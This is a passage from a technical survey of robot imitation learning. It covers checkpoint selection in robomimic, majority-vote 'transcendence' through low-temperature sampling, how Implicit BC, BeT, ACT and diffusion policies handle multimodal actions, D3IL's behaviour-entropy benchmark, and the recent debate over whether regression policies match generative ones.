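Teams still have reason to keep their weaker recordings, because adding them to an existing set from the better operators raised success at all four dataset sizes that Guo and colleagues tested. For a new set, however, a demonstration by the worse operators takes 1.93 times as long to record, so matching the better operators on Square takes about three times the total recording time. Hiring the worse operators therefore saves money only if they earn less than about a third as much per hour. These figures come from four people and two simulated tasks.

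### The lowest loss picks the wrong policy

A training run produces many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and someone has to choose one. In image classification, the usual choice is the one with the lowest held-out loss, but as noted earlier, this works badly for robomimic's policies. These are BC-RNN's success rates on the single-operator data, in percent:

| Task and input | Lowest held-out loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
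|---|---|---|---|
| Square, exact positions | 7 | 74 | 84 |
| Square, images | 35 | 65 | 82 |
| Transport, exact positions | 4 | 59 | 71 |
| Transport, images | 0 | 59 | 72 |

In training on exact positions, the loss on held-out demonstrations usually reached its minimum after 100 to 300 of the 2,000 rounds, but the success rate kept rising long afterwards. Holding out 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10% did not help. With 30% held out, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the Square task had a success rate of 3%, while the best checkpoint reached 81%.

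One likely reason is that the loss depends on the policy's confidence as well as its movements. Suppose a prediction is 1 mm from the recorded movement and its bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 mm. The loss, ignoring a constant term, is 0.5. If further training narrows the standard deviation to 0.2 mm without moving the prediction, the loss rises to ln 0.2 + 12.5, or about 10.9. The arm still moves as before, because robomimic's rollouts replace the learned standard deviation with one close to zero.

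Confidence can't fully explain why a lower held-out loss doesn't reliably mean a more successful policy. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared policies trained on squared error, which doesn't depend on a policy's confidence, and found that the more successful ones did not have a lower held-out loss. They argue that success depends more on whether a policy's actions remain plausible when the observation is unfamiliar, which held-out demonstrations hardly test.

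Mandlekar and colleagues tested every checkpoint in the simulator and reported the best, which makes their scores somewhat too high. In runs with exact positions, they tested each of 40 checkpoints on 50 rollouts. If all 40 had a true success rate of 70%, the highest measured rate would still average about 83%. Luck may therefore explain part of the gap between the last and best checkpoints, but not a gap as large as 7% to 84%. Testing every checkpoint on a real robot is impractical, so the team ran only the last one, 30 times on each task. It succeeded in 97% of attempts at Lift, 73% at Can and 3% at Tool Hang.

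### What robomimic covers, and where its scores stand

Robomimic tests whether a policy tolerates demonstrations of mixed quality and starting positions that don't exactly match those in its training data. In some tasks, these positions vary little. According to *DIA* (2026), the cube in Lift starts within 3 cm of the table's centre along each axis, and the nut in Square starts in a strip 11.5 cm long and 0.5 cm wide, though both can have any rotation. The can may start almost anywhere in its bin, but the objects in Transport move by at most 5 mm along each axis, so Transport mainly tests long, coordinated movement. No task introduces new objects, scenes or goals, and the score, unlike D3IL's, doesn't measure how many different solutions a policy can produce.

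The single-operator tasks are now close to solved. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) reports an average of 93.8% over the five tasks for its own method and 91.2% for Diffusion Policy. Tool Hang was the hardest task, at 84.2% and 77.2% respectively. The paper also lists 71% on Can for a recurrent policy much like BC-RNN, which scored 98% to 100% in 2021. The 2.6-point difference between the two leading methods means little when results for similar policies differ by over 25 points between papers. In the paper's tests with larger shifts in starting position, diffusion and flow policies succeeded less often as the shifts grew.

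Data from six operators remain harder to learn from, and *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) uses them for that reason. *SERNF* (2026) learned from images by imitation and reached 96% on Can but only 61% on Square. BC-RNN had scored 77% on Square in 2021, though that was the score of its best checkpoint. Offline reinforcement learning raised SERNF's Square score to 68%, so the poor results of offline reinforcement learning in 2021 don't apply to every method of that kind.

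### How a copy can beat the people it copies

Pooling operators has a cost in robomimic, but it can also produce a policy that is better than any of its demonstrators. Suppose three people each choose between left and right, each is correct with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. The majority is correct if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

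With 25 such people, the majority would be correct about 98% of the time.

A policy trained on their pooled choices learns how often each option occurs. If it samples its actions in those proportions, it is right 70% of the time, no better than any one of them. To follow the majority, it has to favour the commoner option, which it can do by sampling at a low temperature. A temperature τ changes each probability p to

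$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

If two of three demonstrators chose left, a policy trained on their choices goes left 67% of the time at a sampling temperature (τ) of 1 and 99.9% of the time at τ = 0.1. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that if every demonstrator is equally represented in every situation, a low temperature is necessary for the policy to outperform the best demonstrator. At τ = 1, the policy's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. They also prove that a low-temperature policy can outperform a single demonstrator whose mistakes are random.

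Shared errors reduce the gain from taking a majority vote. Suppose all three people are wrong in the same 20% of situations and each is independently right 87.5% of the time in the rest, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority is then right 76.6% of the time, and adding more people like them cannot raise that above 80%. If all their errors fall in the same 30% of situations, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each person alone.

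### Chess, and after

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained networks to predict the next character in written game records, without giving them the board positions or the rules. They trained each network only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

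At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither exceeded the rating limit of its training data. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the explanation that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

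The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Moves in common positions did vary less in the datasets with higher rating caps. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because there were only three datasets and skill and variety changed together. The measure also excludes most of the middle game, where positions rarely recur. The team stresses that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

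Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the test with simulated experts writing about fictional facts. A language model trained on 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. The experts' wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was still the most common even without a majority. When non-experts share a misconception, choosing the most common answer fails, but a model can still do better than every expert if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues also consider questions that combine facts known to different experts. Cancelling errors is not enough to answer these, because the model has to generalise to a combination that nobody demonstrated.

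Robomimic's rollouts already use a partial equivalent of low temperature. The policy still picks among its bell curves in the learned proportions, but their width is set near zero, which removes the noise around each movement. This raised BC-RNN's score on the six-operator Transport data from 55% to 65% and made no clear difference on Square. Removing the noise can't correct a habit that the operators share, such as slowness. Guo and colleagues found that the worse operators took 1.74 times as long as the better ones to get from grasping the nut to placing it, and the ratio was 1.95 for policies trained on the two groups.

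## Tasks with several correct solutions: from Implicit BC in 2021 to D3IL in 2024

### Why the average action hits the obstacle

Two demonstrations can conflict even when both are good. In *Behavior Transformers*, Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) trained policies on 200 recordings of a dot travelling around a block, some passing it on the left and others on the right. Researchers call actions multimodal when several distinct ones are good responses to the same observation. The policy trained with squared error predicted zero, halfway between the two turns.

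Let −1 be a turn to the left and +1 a turn to the right, and suppose that half the demonstrators chose each. If the policy predicts *a*, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac12(a+1)^2+\tfrac12(a-1)^2=a^2+1.$$

The error is smallest at *a* = 0, which steers straight into the block. Predicting either correct turn gives twice that error. If 70% of the demonstrators turn right, the error is smallest at 0.4, a turn that nobody made. More recordings of the same kind only bring the prediction closer to the average.

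Training on absolute error gives the median instead, which here is the more common turn. But a policy that predicts a whole sequence of movements takes the median of each number separately, and *The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) points out that these medians can together form a sequence that nobody demonstrated.

How much harm averaging does depends on how long the recordings conflict. Once the dot has drifted a little to the left, most recordings that passed through that spot continue left, and so does their average. A squared-error policy can therefore get past the block if something pushes it to one side early enough.

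### Scoring, sorting and coding actions

A generative policy samples an action from a learned distribution instead of averaging the demonstrated actions. Robomimic's BC-RNN, for example, samples from a mixture of five Gaussians.

Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, trained a network to score actions instead of producing them. It takes an observation *o* and a candidate action *a* and returns a number E(o, a), the energy, which should be low for good actions. The policy then searches for the action with the lowest energy. During training, a program pairs each recorded action with a set of counter-examples ã, which are other possible actions, and the loss is

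$$-\log\frac{e^{-E(o,a)}}{e^{-E(o,a)}+\sum_j e^{-E(o,\tilde a_j)}}.$$

This loss falls as the energy of the recorded action drops below that of the counter-examples. Going left and going right can both end up with low energy, while the action between them, which leads to a collision, has high energy.

Implicit BC also copes with abrupt changes in behaviour. Florence and colleagues tested this on a particle that has to switch suddenly from one goal to another, with only one correct action at each moment. Implicit policies reached 95% success in up to 16 dimensions, while squared-error policies did so only in up to 8. An advantage for Implicit BC is therefore not always evidence of multimodal actions. The method's main weakness is training, because the counter-examples give only a rough estimate of how all the other actions score. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, found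 that Implicit BC's success rate fluctuated during training, which made it hard to choose a checkpoint.

Shafiullah and colleagues' Behavior Transformer (BeT) first groups all similar recorded actions into *k* clusters. The network then outputs a probability for each cluster and a small correction to each cluster's centre. To act, the policy picks a cluster at random according to these probabilities and adds the correction to its centre. If it picks the cluster centred on −1 and the correction is 0.05, the action is −0.95.

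*Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024) explains that when *k* is too small, different actions share a cluster, and when it is too large, a single kind of action is split among several. BeT makes a new random choice at every step, so it may pick left at one step and right at the next. However, it sees several past observations, which can help it stay on one side.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives the network a code for which solution the demonstrator chose. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used one in ACT, the policy that introduced action chunking to many robotics researchers. During training, an encoder compresses the recorded action sequence into a short list of numbers, *z*, and a decoder reconstructs the sequence from *z* and the observation. If *z* indicates that the demonstrator went left, the decoder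 doesn't need to average the left and right actions.

When the policy acts, it has no recorded sequence to encode, so it draws *z* from random noise instead. To make this work, training includes a penalty that keeps the codes close to that noise. But the penalty also raises the loss whenever *z* stores information. Recording which of two equally likely turns the demonstrator made takes ln 2, or about 0.69, units of information. At ACT's penalty weight of 10, that adds about 6.9 to the loss, while the reconstruction error in Kang's trained models was only about 0.09. The network can therefore sometimes reach a lower loss by ignoring *z*. Mazza, Datres and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, prove that the information in *z* is at most a constant divided by the penalty weight, so a strong enough penalty removes the choice between solutions altogether.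 When a policy produces only one of the solutions in its training data, this is called mode collapse.

When acting, ACT sets *z* to zero instead of drawing it at random, so it produces one action sequence per observation. The original paper reported that removing the encoder cut the average success rate on two simulated tasks from 35% to 2%, but Kang could not reproduce the drop. On human demonstrations of one of the tasks, *z* hardly improved the reconstruction at any penalty weight from 0.001 to 10. These results suggest that *z* contributes little to ACT's success rate of 80–90% on real tasks such as slotting in a battery.

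### Diffusion, step by step

Chi and colleagues adapted diffusion, a method that programs use to generate images, to robot actions. Their policy, Diffusion Policy, learns to remove noise from an action sequence. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program takes a recorded action sequence A⁰ and the observation O that preceded it.
2. It picks a noise level *k* at random and adds random noise ε of that size to every number in the sequence.
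3. The network receives the noisy sequence, the observation and *k*, and predicts the noise.
4. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise.

To act, the policy starts with a sequence of pure noise and cleans it up gradually. At each step it computes

$$A^{k-1}=\alpha\left(A^k-\gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O,A^k,k)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)\right).$$

ε_θ is the network's prediction, γ sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract, and the last term adds a little fresh noise. The factor α, slightly below 1, keeps the process stable. When *k* reaches zero, the robot executes the first part of the cleaned sequence, takes a new observation and starts again from noise.

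The loss is still a squared error, so the policy still averages the recorded actions, but it weights each one by how likely it is to have produced the noisy value the policy sees. Suppose again that half the demonstrators chose −1 and half +1, and that the noisy value is *y*. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the original action is tanh(y/σ²), which lies between −1 and 1. For *y* = 0.5 and heavy noise (σ = 2), the estimate is 0.12, since either turn could easily have produced that value. For the same *y* and light noise (σ = 0.5), it is 0.96. The early steps therefore move the action only slightly, and the later ones move it towards the turn on whichever side it has reached. Because the starting noise is random, the policy goes left in some rollouts and right in others.

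Predicting a sequence of actions also keeps the robot from switching between solutions at every step. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight actions before taking a new observation worked best on most of their tasks. Longer sequences made the robot slow to react. Running the network many times per decision takes time, so although they trained with 100 noise levels, they used only 10 on a real robot, where each decision took a tenth of a second.

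A diffusion policy can still produce actions that lie between two solutions. It turns starting noise into actions, and a smooth change in the noise gives a smooth change in the action. Mazza and colleagues prove that such a policy can cover many separate solutions only if its output changes very sharply at the borders between them or sometimes lands in the gaps.

### Relay Kitchen, Block-Push and Push-T

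Researchers first compared these methods on three simulated tests. *Relay Policy Learning* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, Relay Kitchen, which has seven objects to operate, including a microwave, a kettle and a light switch. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 566 demonstrations, operating four of the objects in each, in an order that varied. A policy's score is the number of objects it operates.

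Block-Push grew out of a simpler task in the Implicit BC paper. In the version by Shafiullah and colleagues, an arm pushes two blocks into two squares. A script recorded 1,000 demonstrations, choosing at random which block to reach first and which square to push each block into, so there are four solutions. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a T-shaped outline and can go around the block on either side. The dataset has 200 human demonstrations, and the score is the share of the outline that the block covers.

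Chi and colleagues compared five policies on the three tests:

| Policy | Relay Kitchen: at least four objects | Block-Push: both blocks in place | Push-T: outline covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-RNN with a mixture | 34% | 1% | 61% |
| Implicit BC | 24% | 0% | 84% |
| BeT | 44% | 71% | 70% |
| Diffusion, convolutional network | 99% | 11% | 91% |
| Diffusion, transformer | 96% | 94% | 79% |

The two diffusion policies represent multimodal actions in the same way, but one scored 11% on Block-Push and the other 94%. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that a policy can't represent several solutions.

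Push-T scores don't measure variety either, because a policy needs only one good way around the block to score well. Chi and colleagues ran each policy repeatedly from a position where going left or right around the block works equally well. The diffusion policy chose each side about equally often and stayed with its choice, while BeT failed to commit to a side. Implicit BC favoured one side but still covered 84% of the outline.

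Shafiullah and colleagues did measure variety. On Block-Push, BeT reached the red block first in 54% of rollouts and the green one in 46%, close to the even split in the data. On Relay Kitchen, they measured how evenly rollouts spread over the possible task orders, using the entropy of the task sequences. The entropy was 2.96 for the demonstrations, 2.47 for BeT and 2.29 for locally weighted regression, a simple method that fits its action to the most similar recorded situations. Locally weighted regression always gives the same action for the same observation, so its variety must have come from differences in what it observed. A spread of outcomes across rollouts therefore doesn't show that a policy can choose between solutions.

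The same study reported that a small squared-error network completed no kitchen tasks, but poor training may account for much of that failure, so the result is weaker evidence against averaging than it appears. Florence and colleagues had trained squared-error policies on three versions of the kitchen data, and theirs completed between 1.7 and 2.2 of four target tasks on average.

Jia and colleagues set out to replace all three tests. They argue that Relay Kitchen varies too little between rollouts to require a policy to react to its observations, and that Push-T is relatively simple and has only two solutions. Block-Push has four solutions, but its scripted demonstrations vary too little. By 2023, the best policies were also close to the maximum score on these tests, which made new methods hard to compare.

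### D3IL: counting the solutions

D3IL stands for Datasets with Diverse Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning. Researchers still use it as a reference point: *Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (2026) cites it as the systematic evaluation of how policies learn diverse human demonstrations. Its main comparison uses five families of tasks for a simulated robot arm:

| Task | What the robot has to do | Solutions | Demonstrations |
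|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Reach a finish line without touching any of six obstacles | 24 routes | 96 |
| Aligning | Push a hollow box to a target position and angle | 2: push from inside or outside the box | 1,000 |
| Pushing | Push two blocks into two zones | 4: which block goes first, and into which zone | 2,000 |
| Sorting | Push two, four or six red and blue blocks into the box of their colour | 20 colour orders with six blocks | 1,560 with six blocks |
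| Stacking | Stack three blocks, one of them upright | 6 orders | 1,095 |

The 20 orders in Sorting are the ways to arrange three red and three blue blocks in a row, treating blocks of the same colour as interchangeable. Demonstrations average about 77 steps in Avoiding and about 629 in Stacking. The released code has two more tasks. In one, the robot inserts three blocks behind a barrier, and in the other it arranges a cup, a banana and a plate.

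Jia and colleagues used several human demonstrators so that the recordings would differ in style and quality. For each task, they collected equal or nearly equal numbers of demonstrations of every solution, such as four for each of the 24 routes in Avoiding, so that the mix of solutions would not depend on the demonstrators' habits. In all tasks except Avoiding, the objects also start in different places each time.

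The balanced data make it possible to score variety. A program labels each rollout with the solution β that the robot used. If π(β) is the share of rollouts that use solution β, and there are |B| solutions, the behaviour entropy is

$$H(\pi(\beta))=-\sum_{\beta\in B}\pi(\beta)\,\log_{|B|}\pi(\beta).$$

Using |B| as the base of the logarithm puts the score between 0 and 1. A policy that always uses the same solution gets 0, and one that uses all of them equally often, as the demonstrations do, gets 1.

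Suppose a policy on Pushing uses the four solutions in 50%, 25%, 25% and 0% of its rollouts. The base-4 logarithm of 0.5 is −0.5 and that of 0.25 is −1, and an unused solution adds nothing. The entropy is

$$0.5\times0.5+0.25\times1+0.25\times1+0=0.75.$$

A policy can get a high entropy without ever choosing between solutions. Imagine four equally common starting arrangements, and a policy that always uses solution A from the first, B from the second, C from the third and D from the fourth. Over all rollouts, each solution has a share of 25%, so the entropy is 1. But anyone who knows the starting arrangement can predict exactly what the robot will do. Jia and colleagues therefore also compute the entropy separately for each of S₀ starting states s₀ and average the results:

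$$\frac{1}{S_0}\sum_{s_0}H(\pi(\beta\mid s_0)).$$

This conditional behaviour entropy is 0 for the imaginary policy, because each starting state leads to only one solution. The published results appear to use the conditional version wherever starting states vary. The deterministic policies in those results score exactly 0 on every task, which would be unlikely with the plain version.

The conditional score rarely reaches 1, because each starting state gets only a few rollouts. Pushing has 30 starting states with 16 rollouts each. A policy that chose among the four solutions with equal probability would still use some more often than others by chance, so its average score would be about 0.93. With six blocks to sort, there are 20 solutions and only 20 rollouts per starting state, so such a policy would average about 0.82.

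### Success without variety

Jia and colleagues tested 11 methods. In their names, MLP marks a simple network that sees only the current observation, and GPT a transformer that sees the last five. ACT marks a transformer that predicts three actions at a time. DDPM and BESO are two forms of diffusion. Each cell gives the success rate in percent and then the entropy, averaged over six training runs with exact object positions as input:

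| Method | How it represents several actions | Avoiding | Aligning | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-MLP | It doesn't | 66.6 / 0 | 70.8 / 0 | 52.2 / 0 |
| VAE-State | VAE | 71.6 / 0.20 | 57.9 / 0.03 | 60.4 / 0.17 |
| BeT-MLP | Clusters | 66.5 / 0.84 | 50.7 / 0.49 | 42.0 / 0.63 |
| Implicit BC | Energy | 76.0 / 0.85 | 63.8 / 0.30 | 57.4 / 0.82 |
| DDPM-MLP | Diffusion | 63.7 / 0.80 | 76.3 / 0.71 | 56.9 / 0.80 |
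| VAE-ACT | VAE | 85.1 / 0.22 | 89.1 / 0.03 | 95.1 / 0.07 |
| BC-GPT | It doesn't | 83.3 / 0 | 83.3 / 0 | 85.5 / 0 |
| BeT | Clusters | 74.7 / 0.84 | 64.5 / 0.54 | 72.4 / 0.79 |
| DDPM-GPT | Diffusion | 92.7 / 0.90 | 83.9 / 0.66 | 84.7 / 0.86 |
| BESO | Diffusion | 95.0 / 0.86 | 86.1 / 0.71 | 79.4 / 0.87 |
| DDPM-ACT | Diffusion | 89.9 / 0.86 | 84.9 / 0.75 | 92.0 / 0.86 |

On Pushing, VAE-ACT succeeds in 95.1% of rollouts and DDPM-ACT in 92.0%. This gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, so success rates barely distinguish the two policies. Their entropies differ much more, at 0.07 for VAE-ACT and 0.86 for DDPM-ACT. A policy that used one solution in 98% of rollouts and a second in the other 2% would have an entropy of 0.07. DDPM-ACT is close to the 0.93 that a policy choosing evenly among the solutions would average. VAE-ACT's entropy is still above zero, so this version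 apparently draws its code *z* at random, unlike the original ACT, but the code makes little difference.

BC-GPT and DDPM-GPT use the same kind of network and the same history, so comparing them isolates the effect of diffusion fairly well. Diffusion hardly changed the success rate on Aligning and Pushing, but it raised the entropy from 0 to 0.66 on Aligning and from 0 to 0.86 on Pushing. BeT's clusters also added variety, but BeT succeeded less often than BC-GPT on all three tasks. On harder tasks, diffusion did raise the success rate. With four blocks to sort, DDPM-GPT succeeded in 34% of rollouts and BC-GPT in 8%. In Stacking, DDPM-GPT placed at least one block in 90% of rollouts and BC-GPT in 24%.

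Much of the variation in success is unrelated to multimodal actions. Replacing the simple network with a transformer raised deterministic cloning's success rate from 52% to 86% on Pushing. The transformer also receives four earlier observations, but on Aligning it reached about 81% with only the current observation and 83% with all five, compared with 71% for the simple network. On that task, the type of network seems to have mattered more than the earlier observations.

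On Avoiding, the deterministic policy BC-GPT has an average success rate of 83.3%, with a standard deviation of 40.8 percentage points between training runs. Five runs at 100% and one at 0% would give exactly these figures. Because the start never changes and a deterministic policy always acts in the same way, every rollout of a trained network follows the same route, which either clears the obstacles or hits one. The 83.3% is therefore the share of trained networks that found a clear route, and running any one of them 480 times gives no more information than running it once.

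Jia and colleagues found that using more noise-removal steps in diffusion policies made behaviour more varied, as measured by entropy, while success stayed about the same. They found no consistent trend when they changed BeT's number of clusters or VAE-ACT's penalty weight. Diffusion was also slower. DDPM-GPT needed about 31 milliseconds per action, compared with 2 for BC-GPT and BeT. DDPM-ACT needed only 13 because it predicts three actions at a time.

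The type of action the policy outputs had an even larger effect. BESO succeeded in 79% of rollouts on Pushing when its actions were velocities and in 1% when they were target positions. Chi and colleagues, however, had found that Diffusion Policy did consistently better with positions. The best type of action apparently depends on the task and its controller.

### More blocks, and images instead of coordinates

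When sorting six blocks, methods that received exact positions had success rates of at most 3.0%. With camera images, success rates on the same task ranged from 57% to 75%. The table gives success rates in percent, with exact positions before the arrow and images after it. "Stack 1" counts rollouts that place at least one block, and "Stack 3" requires the full stack.

| Method | Aligning | Sort 4 | Sort 6 | Stack 1 | Stack 3 |
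|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-MLP | 71 → 15 | 6 → 67 | 2 → 64 | 3 → 53 | 0 → 0 |
| DDPM-MLP | 76 → 23 | 3 → 76 | 0 → 75 | 24 → 65 | 0 → 0 |
| VAE-ACT | 89 → 17 | 57 → 72 | 2 → 60 | 31 → 57 | 0 → 2 |
| DDPM-GPT | 84 → 32 | 34 → 77 | 1 → 71 | 90 → 70 | 12 → 1 |
| BESO | 86 → 36 | 19 → 76 | 2 → 72 | 91 → 66 | 10 → 0 |
| DDPM-ACT | 85 → 28 | 30 → 66 | 0 → 64 | 63 → 75 | 10 → 24 |

Exact positions are the easier input on Aligning, because the box has to end up at a precise angle that is hard to judge from an image of 96 by 96 pixels. In Sorting, images are easier, because a policy that uses positions receives them as one long list. Three red and three blue blocks can appear in that list in 36 different orders that all describe the same scene, and a simple network has to learn what to do for each of them. An image has no such order. Florence and colleagues saw a similar gap on a task in which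 people had swept 50 to 100 particles into a target zone. Policies scored about 29% from lists of positions and up to 83% from images.

How the team chose checkpoints could explain part of the gap. For policies that used images, it tested each one in the simulator at ten points during training and kept the most successful version. For policies that used exact positions, it kept the version with the lowest held-out loss, because running so many simulations required too much computation. Choosing by held-out loss gave poor checkpoints in robomimic, so some of the policies that failed at Sorting may have had better versions that nobody tested. Checkpoint choice can't explain the result on Aligning, where policies that used images did worse despite the more favourable selection rule.

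Stacking was the hardest task for nearly every method. The best policy, DDPM-ACT with images, completed the full stack in 24% of rollouts. Given exact positions, BESO placed a first block more often than DDPM-ACT (91% of rollouts against 63%), but its behaviour was less varied (an entropy of 0.38 against 0.76). Entropy is harder to interpret when a policy rarely succeeds, because an attempt that ends early may not show which order the robot would have followed. The near-zero entropies for sorting six blocks from exact positions are therefore not evidence of mode collapse.

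### Learning from a tenth of the data

Balanced datasets are expensive, since every extra solution needs its own recordings. Jia and colleagues trained the methods on smaller parts of the Aligning data. These are the success rates in percent, followed by the entropy:

| Method | 100 demonstrations | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-MLP | 0 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 59 / 0 | 71 / 0 |
| BC-GPT | 16 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 83 / 0 |
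| VAE-ACT | 15 / 0.01 | 67 / 0.03 | 89 / 0.04 | 89 / 0.03 |
| DDPM-ACT | 36 / 0.31 | 73 / 0.66 | 81 / 0.68 | 85 / 0.75 |
| BESO | 44 / 0.26 | 74 / 0.53 | 81 / 0.57 | 86 / 0.71 |

With 100 demonstrations, the diffusion policies did best, although learning two solutions might be expected to take more data than learning one. Jia and colleagues suggest that diffusion acts as a regulariser, which keeps a large transformer from fitting a small dataset too closely. Another possibility is that averaging does the most damage when demonstrations are few. Neither explanation fully accounts for VAE-ACT, which had nearly caught up with the diffusion policies at 250 demonstrations and was ahead of them at 500, with almost no variety in its solutions at any dataset size. The experiment covers only one task with two solutions, so it can't establish how much data a policy needs to learn 20 solutions.

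### Only known solutions count

D3IL mostly tests generalisation to new starting positions, the easiest of the five levels. The blocks start in new places, but within the same areas as in the demonstrations and with the same colours, shapes and goals. The Avoiding task doesn't test even this, because its start is fixed. Since its data also include every route that counts, a policy could score perfectly by storing one recording of each route and replaying one at random each time.

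High entropy is evidence that a policy has kept the solutions it was shown, but not that it would find a new one, because the set of solutions is the same in training and testing. A stricter test, which D3IL doesn't include, would remove every demonstration of one route through the obstacles from the training data, then block all the other routes during testing. A policy would fail if it had learned only the recorded routes, but might succeed if it had learned to steer through gaps.

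The entropy score is also highest for an even spread, which is the right target only because the team balanced the data. Without that balancing, people may well favour some solutions. If they used four solutions in 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of their demonstrations, a policy that copied those proportions exactly would score 0.68, while a less faithful one that chose evenly would score 1. The labels are also coarse, since two rollouts that push the blocks in the same order count as the same solution even if one robot nudges a block around a corner and the other shoves it straight across the table.

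## Whether a policy needs to reproduce human variety: the dispute since 2025

D3IL gives a policy credit for using every solution that people demonstrated, but a robot needs only one to finish a task. Pan and colleagues therefore argue that a controller, unlike an image generator, does not have to produce varied outputs. Learning the full range of human behaviour may then be unnecessary, and a regression policy, which predicts a single action, might do as well as a generative one.

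The opposing case is that a policy needs variety when conditions change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, point out that demonstrations can't cover everything a robot will meet. A new obstacle may block one demonstrated route and leave another open, and a policy that has kept only the blocked route will fail even though its training data included the open one. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, add that some programs choose the best of several actions suggested by a policy, which gains them little if the suggestions are all alike.

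Both positions could be right, because Pan and colleagues tested policies on unaltered benchmarks. They leave open whether their conclusion holds for long-range planning, large-scale pretraining or later improvement by reinforcement learning.

### The same network with and without noise

Earlier comparisons of generative and regression policies often gave the generative policy a better network. Pan and colleagues removed that advantage on 28 benchmarks, with inputs ranging from exact positions to images and written instructions. Their generative policies used flow matching, a relative of diffusion that moves random noise towards an action, here in nine steps. Their regression policies used the same network, with zeros in place of the noise, and learned to predict the action directly. They repeated the comparison with three network designs and with π0, a large pretrained robot model.

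The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a few tasks. Regression came close to flow on Push-T and Relay Kitchen, which researchers often cite as tasks that require a policy to represent several solutions. The clear gaps were on high-precision tasks, such as robomimic's Tool Hang.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether the flow policies produced more than one solution for the same observation. For each observation, they drew 64 actions and executed the average. If half the draws had gone left around an obstacle and half right, the average would have hit it. But compared with ordinary sampling, averaging lowered the score only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T and from 0.99 to 0.97 on Relay Kitchen. This test could miss a brief split, because once the robot has drifted to one side, all the draws may go the same way again. The team therefore also sampled actions where a split seemed most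 likely, such as on the T's axis of symmetry, and found a single cluster each time.

Another test removed conflicting actions from the data. The team recorded new demonstrations from a trained flow policy with its starting noise fixed at zero, so that it always took the same action in the same state. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, so it must have some advantage other than representing several solutions. But the gap was smaller than with the original human data, where flow won by 78% to 58%. Inconsistent human actions may therefore explain much of the original gap, although a network's movements may also be easier for another network to copy.

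### A policy with two steps and no choice

To find out what else helps, Pan and colleagues built a policy with two steps. The network first guesses the action from the observation, then receives its own guess and improves it. If *a* is the recorded action, *o* the observation and *z* random noise, the training loss is

$$\|\pi(o,\,0,\,0)-a\|^2+\|\pi(o,\;0.9a+0.1z,\;0.9)-a\|^2.$$

The last input indicates which step the network is on. The noise appears only in training. When the policy acts, it multiplies its first prediction by 0.9 and feeds the result back into the network, so the same observation always produces the same action.

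These are percentage scores for policies that received exact positions. The first number in each cell comes from the best network design and its best checkpoints, and the second is the average over all three designs and their last five checkpoints.

| Task | Flow, nine steps | Regression | Two-step policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 98 / 93 | 95 / 87 | 97 / 93 |
| Relay Kitchen, four objects | 100 / 96 | 98 / 90 | 100 / 96 |
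| Square, six operators | 90 / 76 | 94 / 65 | 92 / 78 |
| Transport, one pair | 88 / 69 | 68 / 50 | 80 / 68 |
| Transport, six pairs | 52 / 34 | 28 / 14 | 62 / 40 |
| Tool Hang | 86 / 66 | 68 / 46 | 92 / 74 |

The gap between regression and flow depends partly on whether one compares their best or average results. On Push-T, regression trails flow by three points with the best network and by six on average.

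The two-step policy matches flow on most of these tasks and beats it on some. Its results on Transport with six pairs of operators are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that policies succeed by representing human variety. The operators differed in habits and skill, yet the two-step policy did best even though it can produce only one action for a given observation.

Noise in training and a second step helped only in combination. Adding noise to one-step regression changed little, and a second step without noise matched regression or did worse. Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit of the combination to "manifold adherence", meaning that when the robot strays into an unfamiliar position, the policy still outputs the kind of action that demonstrators used nearby. They measured this by pushing the robot slightly off a demonstrated path, looking up the actions recorded in the most similar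 states, and calculating how far the policy's action was from the nearest weighted combination of them. Flow and the two-step policy came closer to such a combination than regression did. Pan and colleagues don't know why the two steps have this effect, and they call the link between adherence and success a conjecture.

### One recorded action per observation

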